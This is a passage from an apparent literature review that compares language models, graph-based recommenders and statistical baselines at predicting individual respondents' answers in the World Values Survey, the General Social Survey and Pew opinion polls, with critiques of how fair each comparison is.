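If the 1,600 examples for a question come from 1,600 people, the match is fair in the sense that both methods have 1,600 known answers to that question. But a nearest-neighbour method depends heavily on how many people it can search. A pool of 1,600 people spread over the survey's 66 countries and territories contains about 24 from each. A group of 24 neighbours would then have to include either nearly all of the person's compatriots in the pool, however different their views, or people from other countries. In the full pool, the 24 neighbours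 are the closest out of about 1,400 compatriots and 90,000 people from other countries.

The claim of better sample efficiency is therefore unproven. It could still be true, because a language model has already learned much about which opinions go together and may need fewer survey answers to learn the rest. To test the claim, researchers would have to run the similar-people method on exactly the people in the training set. A good test would also include a stronger statistical method, such as regression or matrix factorization.

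### Demographics instead of answers

Jiang and colleagues also tried describing people by demographic facts alone. This produced less accurate predictions than the value statements did, and adding the facts to a prompt that already contained the statements made little difference.

Later work on the same survey also suggests that age, education and country are useful mainly when there is no more direct evidence of a person's values. In *ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered as 480 respondents from 12 countries. When each person's profile covered every category of question, removing the demographics lowered accuracy from 90.8% to 90.5%. These scores are so high because the profile summarized the same answers the model then had to give. When the profile left out the category being predicted, removing the demographics lowered accuracy more, from 57.4%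 to 54.8%.

A prompted model may use a person's demographics badly. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models a respondent's country, age group, sex, education and type of settlement, and asked them to predict the person's answers to 16 World Values Survey questions. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Llama. The main baseline was a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. All four models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline, and they remained behind when near misses earned partial credit.

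The lookup table uses other people's answers to the target question and the models don't, so this comparison is uneven in the same way as the one between GPT-4o and majority vote. But Chen and colleagues also found that the models greatly overestimated how well demographics predict opinion, and missing averages can't explain that error. The models exaggerated the differences between groups for nearly every combination of question and group, and the larger models did so at least as much as the smallest one. This error moves predictions away from the overall average in roughly the right direction, but too far.

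Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, compared prompts with and without demographics, using 31 questions from the survey's US sample and up to eight facts about each person. Adding demographics did not clearly improve the results overall. Results for most questions hardly changed, but they got noticeably worse for a few questions and some under-represented groups. The two models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, are small, and Llama-2 is old, so this is weaker evidence about current systems than Chen and colleagues' comparison.

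### Differences between groups of people

The tested models' accuracy on IndieValueCatalog also varied across demographic groups. Jiang and colleagues measure this variation with a Value Inequity Index. For each demographic characteristic, such as region or income, they calculate accuracy within every group and take the standard deviation across groups. They then average these standard deviations over the characteristics. A model that predicted all groups equally well would score zero.

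Some groups are easier to predict than others, so such gaps do not necessarily measure how well the models understand each group. If 90% of people in one country give the same answer and another country is evenly split, a majority vote within each country scores 90% in the first and 50% in the second. The majority vote's index would be well above zero, although it treats both countries the same way.

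Wang and colleagues gave a model profiles in the IndieValueCatalog style, with the target category removed, and its accuracy ranged from 47.0% in Brazil to 58.2% in Egypt. It scored only 50.6% for the United States, which suggests that accuracy depends on more than familiarity with a country. On religious questions, the model was right 84.2% of the time for Egyptians and 35.4% for Japanese respondents. Across countries and categories, accuracy was lower where people's answers were more evenly spread (the correlation between accuracy and a standard measure of spread was −0.58).

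How well models use the evidence also depends on the method and the country. In Wang and colleagues' own method, language models each prompted as a sociologist specializing in one category summarize a person's answers, and another model then answers as that person. This raised accuracy by 13.7 points in Britain and 11.1 in the United States, but by only 0.1 in Egypt and 1.0 in Kenya. Wang and colleagues suggest that a structured summary helps more in countries where people hold a wider mix of values. Alternatively, the summaries may rely on assumptions about how opinions fit together that describe Western respondents better. Comparing each country's score with that of its own majority vote would help distinguish these explanations.

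### Later models

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what a model can do at the end of 2026. Several later studies use individual World Values Survey records, but none repeats the comparison with predictions from similar people.

Wang and colleagues come closest to a rerun. They removed a whole category from the profile, which makes the test harder because the model can't rely on the most closely related questions. The IndieValueCatalog format then scored 52.1% on average, against 57.4% for their summaries. Neither figure can be compared with GPT-4o's 63.5%, because the people, the model and the scoring rule all differ. Without a majority vote or another statistical baseline, we also can't tell whether 57.4% is good. The model did best on security, at 71.2%, and worst on the questions used to identify post-materialists, at 42.2%.

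In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model to adapt to individuals in general would help it predict World Values Survey respondents' answers. They collected more than 40 data sources, many of which record individual opinions and preferences. They trained three models on some of these and kept others, including the World Values Survey, for testing. The models then predicted a respondent's answers from up to 21 of the same person's earlier answers.

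| Model | Before any chat training | Developer's chat version | After Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% | 40.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.1% | 40.6% | 44.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% | 39.4% | 41.7% |

The chat versions, which most people use, were slightly less accurate than the raw models. They also put far too much probability on their predictions. The raw Gemma model gave people's actual answers a typical probability of about 22%, while the chat version gave them less than 2%. Sorensen and colleagues suspect that chat training biases a model's predictions too strongly for a few examples to correct. Results from a prompted chat model may therefore understate how well the underlying model could use a person's answers.

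Their own training improved accuracy by between 0.1 and 3.2 points. In IndieValueCatalog, training on World Values Survey answers put an eight-billion-parameter model 11.2 points ahead of GPT-4o. The two experiments differ in too many ways, including the number of earlier answers, for a strict comparison. Still, the contrast suggests that fine-tuning helps mostly by showing the model how other people answered the same questions, and much less by making it better at modelling people.

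In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) tested six of the most recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model predicted how satisfied 93,901 respondents were with life, on a ten-point scale, from their characteristics and some of their attitudes. All six correctly predicted higher satisfaction for people with higher incomes, but somewhat overestimated how much satisfaction rises with income. Within income groups, their predictions varied less than the real answers, by 24% for Gemini and up to 60% for GPT.

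A narrow spread is a fault in a synthetic population meant to be realistic, but a good method for predicting individuals should produce some narrowing, because the best guess is close to the average when the evidence about a person is weak, as with the ridge regression in the previous section. For a well-calibrated linear prediction, the spread of the predictions divided by the spread of the answers equals the correlation between predictions and answers. GPT's ratio of 0.40 would be right if its predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.40. Gemini's ratio of 0.76 is closer to the spread of people's answers, but it would be justified only by a correlation of 0.76 within income groups, which is a lot to expect for a single question about life satisfaction. Powdthavee's comparison concerns spreads and averages, so it doesn't show which model predicts individuals better.

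The wording of the request can also change the results. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with those of whole countries instead of individuals. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B came closer to a country's real answers when asked to predict what someone from that country would say than when asked to answer as that person. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did equally well either way. If this holds for individuals, some of the low scores for role-playing models are due to the instruction to play a role.

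A current model given 200 of a person's statements might well beat GPT-4o's 63.5%. To beat predictions based on similar people, it would have to improve on GPT-4o by more than ten points on the polar version, without seeing anyone else's answers.

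## Fifty years of the General Social Survey

American adults have answered questions about religion, politics, work, family and sex in the General Social Survey since 1972. Each wave uses a new sample, drops some questions and adds others. Kim and Lee aimed to fill the resulting gaps for the 33 waves up to 2021. They first posted their results in 2023 and revised them in 2026.

Kim and Lee reduced every answer to yes or no. "Strongly agree" and "agree" both count as yes, and "neither" counts as no. Predicting yes or no is easier than predicting how strongly someone agrees, and they acknowledge that the simplification favours their method.

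### A recommender that reads the questions

Their model describes each answer by three lists of 50 numbers:

- *The question.* Kim and Lee ran the text of each question through Alpaca-7B, a small open language model from 2023, and recorded the numbers its network had computed by the last word. An extra layer, trained on the survey, condenses these to 50.
- *The person.* Each person's list starts out random, and training adjusts it to fit the person's known answers.
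- *The year.* Each wave has a list of its own, learned in the same way, so that predictions can follow changes in opinion over time.

The model joins the three lists into one list of 150 numbers, x<sub>0</sub>, and passes it through three "cross layers". Each computes

x<sub>l+1</sub> = x<sub>0</sub> ⊙ (W<sub>l</sub>x<sub>l</sub> + b<sub>l</sub>) + x<sub>l</sub>,

where W<sub>l</sub> and b<sub>l</sub> are learned weights and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The multiplication lets the person, the question and the year interact. Suppose one number measures how religious a person is and another how much a question has to do with religion. Their product is large only when both are large, so it can change the predictions for religious people on religious questions and leave the rest alone. Matrix factorization also multiplies a person's numbers by a question's numbers, but only two at a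 time. Three cross layers can multiply up to four together, including the year's. Ordinary neural-network layers then turn the result into a probability of yes.

Alpaca plays a small part in the prediction model. It processes each question without any information about the respondents, so its output is the same for all 68,846 people. When Alpaca is asked directly about sex between two adults of the same sex, its answer is "not wrong at all", but the prediction model does not use that answer. Everything that distinguishes one person from another comes from their survey answers, about 210 per person. The model is therefore a recommender system, like one that learns viewers' tastes from their ratings and uses a plot summary of each film. It is very different from a chatbot that guesses what a described person would say.

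Kim and Lee froze Alpaca, so training on the survey didn't change it. When they let training change parts of it, AUC rose by less than 0.001 for missing answers and by at most 0.007 for new questions. Adding demographic facts made no significant difference either, much as in Jiang and colleagues' experiments on the World Values Survey.

### Missing answers and unasked years

Kim and Lee tested three tasks, hiding about a tenth of the data at a time until they had hidden everything once. For missing answers, they hid single answers at random. For years when a question wasn't asked, they hid all the answers to a question from a particular wave. For new questions, they hid every answer to a question across all waves. They also tried GPT-J-6B and the much smaller RoBERTa-large in place of Alpaca.

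| Method | Missing answers, AUC | Unasked years, AUC | New questions, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender with Alpaca-7B | 0.868 | 0.862 | 0.701 |
| Recommender with GPT-J-6B | 0.866 | 0.861 | 0.661 |
| Recommender with RoBERTa-large | 0.860 | 0.854 | 0.573 |
| Matrix factorization | 0.856 | 0.807 | not possible |
| MICE | 0.780 | 0.727 | not possible |

The language features barely improve predictions of missing answers. The Alpaca version's AUC is 0.012 higher than that of matrix factorization, but its accuracy is 78.3% against 78.4%. Its lead in AUC grows to about 0.03 when the missing answers follow a pattern.

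The difference is clearer for years when a question wasn't asked. If the survey didn't ask about same-sex marriage in 1996, nobody interviewed that year has an answer to that question. A method can still predict their answers from what they said on other questions and from how people in other years answered the marriage question. The Alpaca version did best when the hidden year fell between years with known answers (0.868), and slightly worse when it came after all of them (0.852) or before them (0.842).

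The choice of language model also makes little difference when a question has known answers from other years. RoBERTa-large is only 0.008 behind Alpaca on these questions, although it is far worse on new ones. The model can learn from the known answers how people respond to a question, so it needs the text for little more than identifying the question.

Kim and Lee report two sets of results for this task. In their main table, the Alpaca version scores 0.862 and matrix factorization scores 0.807, but in a later comparison they score 0.829 and 0.728. The difference may come from which questions each test included. The main result covers 12.0 million hidden answers, all to questions that the survey also asked in some other year. The lower scores match a test on a single tenth of the data, containing 1.43 million hidden answers. Ten tenths of that size would contain 14.3 million answers, nearly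 all of the dataset, so this test probably included questions that the survey asked in only one year. When that year is hidden, these become new questions, and matrix factorization predicts 0 for everybody on new questions.

A rough calculation supports this. About 17% of all answers are missing from the main result. If matrix factorization gives all of them the same score of 0, and yes answers are as common among them as elsewhere, its AUC should fall to about

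0.83² × 0.807 + (1 − 0.83²) × 0.5 = 0.71,

which is close to the reported 0.728. The better comparison for unasked years is therefore 0.862 against 0.807, because the other pair mixes in a task that matrix factorization can't do.

### How much of the lead comes from question averages

Even the smaller gap may come more from predicting question averages better than from predicting individuals better. Kim and Lee also averaged the predictions for each question and year and compared these averages with the true ones. The typical error was 3.8 percentage points for the Alpaca version and 10.8 for matrix factorization. For questions with answers from only one other year, matrix factorization was off by 21.5 points. Repeating the one known average would almost certainly have been more accurate, since opinions rarely move that far between waves.

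The likely cause is the form of matrix factorization that Kim and Lee used. Recommender systems usually include a separate term for each item's average rating. This version has none, so the penalty pulls its predictions for questions with few answers towards 0, meaning "no". Such errors lower pooled AUC a lot. Kim and Lee didn't test matrix factorization with question averages added, which would be a stronger baseline.

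They did test simple trend lines, which predict a question's average from its averages in other years and use no information about individuals. The best of these had a typical error of about 3.3 points, slightly better than the Alpaca version. But a trend line needs at least two other years of data, so it can't be used on the hardest questions. With exactly two other years, the Alpaca version had the lower error, 4.7 points against 5.5.

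The method is most useful for questions that the survey has rarely asked. Of the survey's questions, 60% appear in only one wave and another 17% in two. The method can also fill in long gaps. In the 1990s, the survey stopped asking about busing children between school districts to integrate schools, and the model predicted that opinion stayed roughly stable afterward. A 2019 Gallup poll with a closely matched question came very close to the model's estimate for that year.

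### New questions

AUC drops to 0.701 for questions that nobody has answered. The model still has a good description of each person from their other answers, but it must infer how the new question relates to the old ones from wording alone. The quality of the language model makes a large difference here. RoBERTa-large scores 0.573, slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Much of the difficulty is in estimating the average answer to each question. The model came within five points of the true average for 73.6% of the unasked years, but for only 17.5% of the new questions. Two-thirds of its estimates for new questions were off by more than ten points.

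Asking some people the new question would fix much of this. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) proposes putting the question to a probability sample, measuring how far the AI predictions differ from those people's real answers, and using that error to correct predictions for a much larger population. If a model predicts 60% support nationally but overestimates support by 8 points in the sample, the corrected figure is 52%. This corrects the average but doesn't make the model any better at distinguishing between individuals.

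### Prompting GPT-4o and Gemini

Kim and Lee also asked two chatbots, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to predict answers from the 2018 wave. Every prompt contained 15 facts, including the respondent's age, religion, party and ideology. Some also included ten of the respondent's answers.

| Information in the prompt | GPT-4o, accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 63.8% | 65.5% |
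| 15 facts and ten random answers | 64.4% | 65.6% |
| 15 facts and the ten most correlated answers | 70.3% | 70.1% |

On the same wave, the Alpaca recommender scored 78.7% for missing answers, 72.3% for unasked years and 67.2% for new questions.

Ten random answers improved the chatbots' accuracy by less than one point, while ten answers correlated with the one they had to predict improved it by about five or six. A little general evidence about a person's outlook evidently did not help them much. Both models are now old and saw only ten of each person's 200 or so answers, so a current model with the full record might gain more from such evidence.

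Kim and Lee conclude that the chatbots roughly match their recommender on new questions, since the chatbots' 70.3% is slightly above the recommender's 67.2%. But the chatbots reached 70.3% with prompts containing the ten answers most correlated with the target question, and nobody can pick those for a question that has no answers yet. The realistic prompts for a new question contain 15 facts or ten random answers, and they scored between 63.8% and 65.6%. The recommender scored higher than all of them, although it also had all of the person's known answers to work from.

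### Scrambling the people and the questions

In their shuffling test, Kim and Lee scrambled one set of lists at a time in the trained model, without retraining it.

| What they shuffled | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.857 | 76.6% |
| Years | 0.849 | 76.1% |
| People | 0.720 | 66.0% |
| Questions | 0.509 | 50.8% |

The last row shows that the model has to identify which question it is predicting, but not whether it understands the wording. If a model identified each question only by a random code number, its performance would collapse in the same way when someone scrambled the codes.

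In the row for people, a model that predicts each answer from a random stranger's list keeps about three-fifths of its advantage over guessing (0.220 out of 0.357). This is because the score pools answers to different questions, and at most about half a percent of the comparisons here are between answers to the same question.

Kim and Lee didn't include the question average among their benchmarks for individual answers, so we don't know what it would score, but it could be high. If the averages were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, predicting each question's average for every respondent would give a pooled AUC of 0.833 and an accuracy of 75%. If most averages were nearer the middle, the AUC might be about 0.76. A person's own answers could add very little in the first case but a good deal in the second.

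AUCs for single questions better show how well the model distinguishes people. Kim and Lee list them for 80 questions in the unasked-years task: the 40 whose answers correlate most with political ideology and the 40 whose answers correlate least. The mean is 0.75 for the first group and 0.66 for the second, both well below the overall 0.862. These means aren't strictly comparable with the overall figure, because they count every question equally and seem to include some that the survey asked only once. Still, they suggest that the model separates individuals only moderately well on a typical question.

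Only six of the 80 questions score above 0.9. All six ask whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion in a particular circumstance, such as being unmarried or too poor to afford more children. When Kim and Lee hid one of these questions for a given year, most of the other five usually stayed in the data.

The model did poorly on some questions. For "I consider myself pro-life", the AUC is 0.388, so the model tended to rank people who agreed below people who didn't. For a question about how far left or right people are in politics, the AUC is 0.510, which is about chance. Kim and Lee suggest that such questions depend on dispositions that the rest of the survey doesn't capture well. This can't be the whole explanation, because both questions have correlations above 0.4 with the respondents' own description of their ideology. Ranking people from liberal to conservative would give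 an AUC of at least about 0.73 on either question.

More likely, the model got the direction of the question wrong. The survey also includes the statement "I consider myself pro-choice", which differs from the pro-life one by a single word. If Alpaca's numbers for the two are similar, the model will predict that the same people agree with both. Newer language models may well give such opposites less similar numbers.

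### Removing the correlated questions

Kim and Lee recognised that closely related questions could make their results look too good, so they ran two checks. In the first, they hid whole modules, which are blocks of questions on one theme, such as the environment or gender roles. This is realistic because the survey's designers tend to add and drop whole modules. But Kim and Lee scored the check on question averages, which depend largely on answers to the same questions in other years. The check therefore can't show whether the model needs related questions to tell individuals apart.

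The second check concerns individuals, but only for one question, whether homosexual couples have the right to marry. Kim and Lee ranked the other questions by how strongly they correlate with it and removed the highest-ranked ones from the training data. The strongest correlation is 0.645, for a question on whether homosexual sex is wrong. Questions on same-sex parents, unmarried couples living together, premarital sex and abortion rank lower, and the fiftieth-ranked question has a correlation of 0.271. Removing the top questions reduced the AUC only slightly.

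They take this as evidence that the model draws on broad belief systems rather than on a few questions that nearly duplicate the target. This is plausible, because many weak predictors together can replace a strong one. Twenty questions that each correlate at 0.25 with the target, and at 0.2 with one another, have a combined correlation of 0.51 with the target.

However, the check probably left in the question closest to the marriage question, a second version that asks whether homosexual couples *should* have the right to marry. Alpaca's numbers for the two versions are almost identical, with a similarity of 0.990 out of 1. The survey never asked both in the same wave, so nobody answered both and their correlation can't be calculated. The second version is therefore not among the 50 most correlated questions. Unless Kim and Lee removed it separately, the model could still learn from it which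 kinds of people support same-sex marriage.

The choice of question also favours their conclusion. Opinions on same-sex marriage correlate with opinions on religion, sex, abortion and gender roles, all of which the survey covers at length. The survey has fewer questions related to trust in the news media or the fairness of the income distribution, and the model does much worse on both (0.523 and 0.599). Repeating the check on a few hundred questions would show how far the result generalizes.

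Other results support the idea of broad belief systems more convincingly. The model accurately predicts many opinions that are almost unrelated to political ideology, including views on private prayer and suicide. It also predicts missing answers better for people with graduate degrees (AUC 0.888) than for those who didn't finish high school (0.853). Political scientists have long argued that educated people's opinions are more tightly connected, which would make them easier to predict from one another. Matrix factorization shows nearly the same gap (0.876 and 0.839), so the gap probably comes from how people answer rather than from Alpaca's training data.

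But the same comparison limits what we can learn about language models from the belief systems. A method that can't process text finds almost as much of the structure as a language model does, at least when many answers to the target question are known. Some of that structure may also come from a shared church, party or generation rather than shared values.

### The same people over eight years

*Semantic Embedding and Synthetic Augmentation for Longitudinal Survey Prediction* (Rezvani, Hyk and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to a panel, a repeated survey of the same people, and replaces Alpaca with an OpenAI text-encoding model. The data come from 15 waves of questions on vaccination, asked of 2,200 Americans between 2016 and 2024. Many questions changed because the survey began with seasonal flu and turned to COVID-19 during the pandemic.

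They also ran the network without the language features, a comparison that isolates what reading the questions contributes.

| Share of data hidden | Random gaps, with language features (AUC) | Random gaps, without | Unasked waves, with language features (AUC) | Unasked waves, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.918 | 0.913 | 0.851 | 0.650 |
| 25% | 0.916 | 0.911 | 0.846 | 0.703 |
| 50% | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.819 | 0.693 |
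| 75% | 0.888 | 0.886 | 0.759 | 0.678 |
| 90% | 0.858 | 0.862 | 0.649 | 0.636 |

For random gaps, the language features make practically no difference, as in the General Social Survey. For waves in which a question was not asked, they raise AUC by 0.20 when 10% of the data is hidden. The benefit shrinks as more data is hidden and is almost gone at 90%, presumably because the network has too few answers to learn what the wording implies.

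The 0.20 gain may overstate what language adds. Without language features, the network scored 0.650 on unasked waves, far below the 0.807 that matrix factorization reached in the General Social Survey, even though a panel should be easier. It may have scored low because it treated a reworded question as unrelated to the earlier one. If so, a researcher could recover part of the gain by matching the old and new wordings by hand.

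Rezvani and colleagues also tried adding artificial respondents, generated by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, to the training data. With half the answers missing at random, this lowered AUC slightly, from 0.891 to 0.883. They suspect that the artificial answers lacked the contradictions found in real people's answers.

A panel, unlike the General Social Survey, also allows a prediction that simply repeats the person's answer from the previous wave. Rezvani and colleagues don't report how accurate that would be. Attitudes to vaccination are probably stable enough to make it a hard baseline to beat, and it requires no model of the person's values.

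## Pew opinion polls and a graph-based recommender

When missing answers were scattered, the language features in Kim and Lee's recommender added almost nothing to the information in other people's answers. *Rethinking LLM Human Simulation* (Suh, Moon and Chang, 2025) introduces GEMS (Graph-basEd Models for Human Simulation), a recommender that predicts missing answers without using any text, and compares it with language models fine-tuned on the same survey. Suh and colleagues first posted the paper in November 2025 and published the final version in July 2026.

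### OpinionQA

Their main dataset is OpinionQA, which Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls of the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. Santurkar and colleagues compared models' own answers with those of 60 demographic groups, rather than those of individuals, to find which groups the models most resemble. Other researchers have since used the individual records to test prediction.

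Suh and colleagues started with about 76,000 people and a subset of 500 contentious questions on which demographic groups differ widely. They kept only people who had answered at least 30 questions, which left 19,000 people, 284 questions and 695,000 answers. The remaining people answered about 37 questions each on average, so roughly 87% of the possible answers are missing. Because these questions divide demographic groups, demographics probably predict the answers better than they would on a typical survey.

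### A graph of people, groups and answer options

The GEMS graph is a network of points joined by lines. It has a point for each person, each of 48 demographic groups (such as Republicans or people aged 30 to 49) and each of the 1,103 answer options. Lines join people to their groups and to the options they picked. Predicting a missing answer means predicting which option a missing line from that person leads to.

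Every point has a list of numbers. The lists for options and groups start at random, and training adjusts them. All people start with the same value, 1, so the model can tell them apart only by their lines. It then updates the lists by message passing, in which each point takes in information from its neighbours. In one version of GEMS, the update for a point w is

new z<sub>w</sub> = σ(W<sub>self</sub> z<sub>w</sub> + Σ<sub>r</sub> W<sub>r</sub> m<sub>w,r</sub>),

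where z<sub>w</sub> is the point's current list, m<sub>w,r</sub> is the average list of its neighbours of type r, the W's are learned weights, and σ replaces negative numbers with zero.

The model does this twice. In the first round, each person's list becomes a mixture of the lists for the groups they belong to and the options they picked. In the second, each option's list mixes in the updated lists of the people who picked it, so it also reflects their other answers. If people who call climate change a low priority also tend to call illegal immigration a top priority, the two options can end up with similar lists.

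To predict person u's answer, the model scores each option c by the product z<sub>u</sub> · z<sub>c</sub>, as matrix factorization does. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(option c) = exp(z<sub>u</sub> · z<sub>c</sub>/τ) / Σ<sub>c′</sub> exp(z<sub>u</sub> · z<sub>c′</sub>/τ),

where the sum covers all the options for the question, and τ is a learned number that controls how strongly the model favours the top option. Suppose the question is how good economic conditions are, and the scores divided by τ are −1 for "excellent", 0 for "good", 2 for "only fair" and 1 for "poor". The probabilities are then 3%, 9%, 64% and 24%, and the model predicts "only fair".

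During training, half of the known answers are repeatedly hidden, and the model learns to predict them from the rest. It has about 420,000 parameters, while Mistral-7B, one of the language models in the comparison, has 7 billion.

The matrix factorization baseline uses the same scores and softmax but fits a separate list directly to each person's answers. GEMS instead computes everyone's list with the same weights, so it can also predict answers for a new person from their groups alone.

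### Missing answers

Suh and colleagues used all the answers from 35% of the people for training and tested the methods on another 60%. For each test person, they left 40% of the answers visible and hid the rest, so the methods had about 15 answers per person on OpinionQA and about 59 on the multiple-choice part of Twin-2K-500.

They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen3-8B. The prompts contained the person's demographics. Some versions also included three or eight of the person's visible answers, taken from the questions closest in meaning to the target question.

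| Method | Information about the test person | OpinionQA | Twin-2K-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | none | 27.9% | 35.1% |
| XGBoost | demographics | 50.2% | 61.9% |
| Matrix factorization | all visible answers | 52.1% | 62.8% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | demographics | 50.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | demographics, eight answers | 56.8% | 66.4% |
| GEMS | demographics, all visible answers | 57.0% | 66.6% |
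| The same person, asked again | – | not available | 81.7% |

GEMS and the best fine-tuned language model are effectively tied, since the 0.2-point gaps between them are hardly larger than the variation between random splits of the data.

The table has no majority vote or question average, so we can't tell how much of each score comes from knowing the most popular answer. With demographics alone, XGBoost and fine-tuned Mistral score almost the same, and so does GEMS when it predicts new people (50.7% on OpinionQA). Adding a person's earlier answers raises Mistral's accuracy by 6.2 points on OpinionQA and 4.5 on Twin-2K-500. About 22 points of the accuracy above random choice on OpinionQA therefore require only demographic information about the person.

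A third dataset, of 3,000 people's answers to 20 questions on grammar and logical reasoning, shows that a high score can be misleading. XGBoost scored 56.4%, even though its only inputs were four ratings each person gave of their own and others' ability before the test. Fine-tuned Mistral scored 57.2% and GEMS 57.9%. All three probably get most of their accuracy by predicting the most popular option, which on an easy question is usually the correct one.

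### Who had more information

The prompts included at most eight of the person's answers, while GEMS used all the visible ones. This matters little on OpinionQA, where going from three answers to eight improved fine-tuned Mistral by half a point. On Twin-2K-500, the same increase added 2.5 points, and the prompt still left out about 50 visible answers. A language model that received all the visible answers might well overtake GEMS.

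The statistical baselines also had less information than GEMS, which used both demographics and the person's answers. XGBoost was given none of the test person's answers, although it can use them as predictors, and matrix factorization was given no demographics. Suh and colleagues attribute GEMS's lead over these methods to the richer structure that message passing can learn, but some of the lead may come from combining the two kinds of information. Jiang and colleagues found that demographics add little once a model has 200 of a person's statements, but demographics probably help more when it has only 15 answers. XGBoost trained on demographics and answers together would have been a much stronger baseline.

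### Prompted models

Prompting without fine-tuning did worse. The best open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, reached 50.7% on OpinionQA, below the 52.1% of matrix factorization. Suh and colleagues also tested four proprietary models:

| Model | Demographics only | With eight answers | With eight answers and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 45.1% | 47.5% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.4% | 49.7% | 52.0% |
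| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2% | 50.6% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.1% | 50.5% | 52.8% |

The reasoning procedure comes from Park and colleagues. The model first writes an expert's observations about the person, then considers why the person might choose each option. With this procedure, Gemini 3 Flash scored slightly higher than matrix factorization, and GPT-5.2 scored about the same as it. That is a good result for models that were given no one else's answers in the experiment, though their training text may have included published Pew results.

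The table also suggests that the prompted models lose accuracy because they start with less accurate estimates of how Americans in general, and groups of Americans, answer these questions. With demographics alone, Gemini is 4.5 points behind fine-tuned Mistral, a much weaker model that has learned from other people's answers. Adding eight of a person's own answers improves Mistral by 6.2 points, and adding eight answers and reasoning improves Gemini by 6.7, so Gemini seems to gain about as much from those answers as Mistral does. GPT-4o's loss to majority vote on the World Values Survey fits the same explanation. The comparison of gains is only approximate, because reasoning might also have helped Gemini when it had demographics alone.

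Suh and colleagues read these results as a sign of diminishing returns from larger prompted models. All four models are about a year old, so a current one might score noticeably higher. But in October 2026, Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl found that three newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Mistral 4 Small, did not always beat simple baselines that use only the similarity between questions.

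Fine-tuning also has less of an advantage when there are few people to learn from. *Aplaud* fine-tuned small models on 200 people at a time and compared them with GPT-5, which received a profile of the person and five of their earlier answers. On a Pew survey about trust in science, the best fine-tuned model scored 79.7% and GPT-5 scored 70.0%. On another about economic inequality, GPT-5 scored 52.1% and the best fine-tuned model scored 51.8%.

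### How a model without text can keep up

GEMS identifies each answer option by its position in the graph and never processes the words. To see whether it succeeds on the same answers as the language model, Suh and colleagues counted how often each was right on OpinionQA:

| | Missing answers | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 53.4% | 40.9% |
| Only GEMS right | 3.6% | 9.3% |
| Only the language model right | 3.4% | 11.0% |
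| Both wrong | 39.6% | 38.8% |

Exactly one of the two methods was right on only 7% of the missing answers, compared with about 49% if their errors were independent. Some overlap in errors is inevitable because some questions are easier than others, but this much suggests that the two methods rely on nearly the same information. Even picking the right method for every answer would give an accuracy of only 60.4%.

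Fine-tuning probably taught the language model the same correlations that GEMS learned. It also brought the three language models' scores much closer together. With eight answers and no fine-tuning, the scores ranged from 37.9% to 45.8%. After fine-tuning, they ranged from 55.6% to 56.8%, so the survey data evidently mattered more than the models' earlier training.

Another possibility is that a person's visible answers limit how accurately any method can predict the rest, and both methods have reached that limit in different ways. The language model might be reasoning about people's outlooks while GEMS uses only the record of who picked which answers. The scores can't rule this out, but they aren't evidence that the language model understands anyone, because GEMS gets the same result without access to the questions' meaning.

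Correlations can still capture what looks like a shared outlook. Suh and colleagues found that the lists of numbers GEMS learned for people varied mainly with political ideology, and then with income. GEMS also gave similar lists to making illegal immigration "a top priority" and treating climate change as "not too important". Before fine-tuning, the language model's internal numbers grouped the options mainly by wording, so "a top priority" for one issue resembled "a top priority" for any other. GEMS learned its arrangement entirely from which answers people gave together, yet that arrangement would be more useful to someone interested in values.

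### New questions

GEMS needs text when nobody has answered a question, because the question's options then have no lines. Suh and colleagues run the text of each question and option through a frozen language model and record its internal numbers, h<sub>c</sub>. They then use ridge regression to find the weights W that best convert these numbers into the lists GEMS has already learned for known options, minimizing

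Σ<sub>c</sub> ‖W h<sub>c</sub> − z<sub>c</sub>‖² + α‖W‖².

For a new question, W h<sub>c</sub> takes the place of the missing list, and the rest of the calculation stays the same. As in Kim and Lee's recommender, the language model receives no information about the person.

To test this, the researchers removed 20% of the questions from the training data entirely.

| Method | OpinionQA | Twin-2K-500 |
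|---|---|---|
| Best prompted small model | 46.2% | 58.1% |
| Best fine-tuned model, demographics only | 47.9% | 56.2% |
| Best fine-tuned model, eight answers | 51.8% | 60.8% |
| One GEMS model | 50.1% | 60.4% |
| Average of 11 GEMS models | 51.7% | not reported |

The fine-tuned language model scores 1.7 points higher than a single GEMS model on OpinionQA. Each method's score varies by a similar amount depending on which questions are held out, so the lead is uncertain. Averaging the probabilities from 11 GEMS models with different random starting points almost closes the gap. Averaging several fine-tuned language models might also help, but Suh and colleagues consider that to require too much computing. Training all 11 GEMS models takes about a tenth of the computing time needed to fine-tune one language model.

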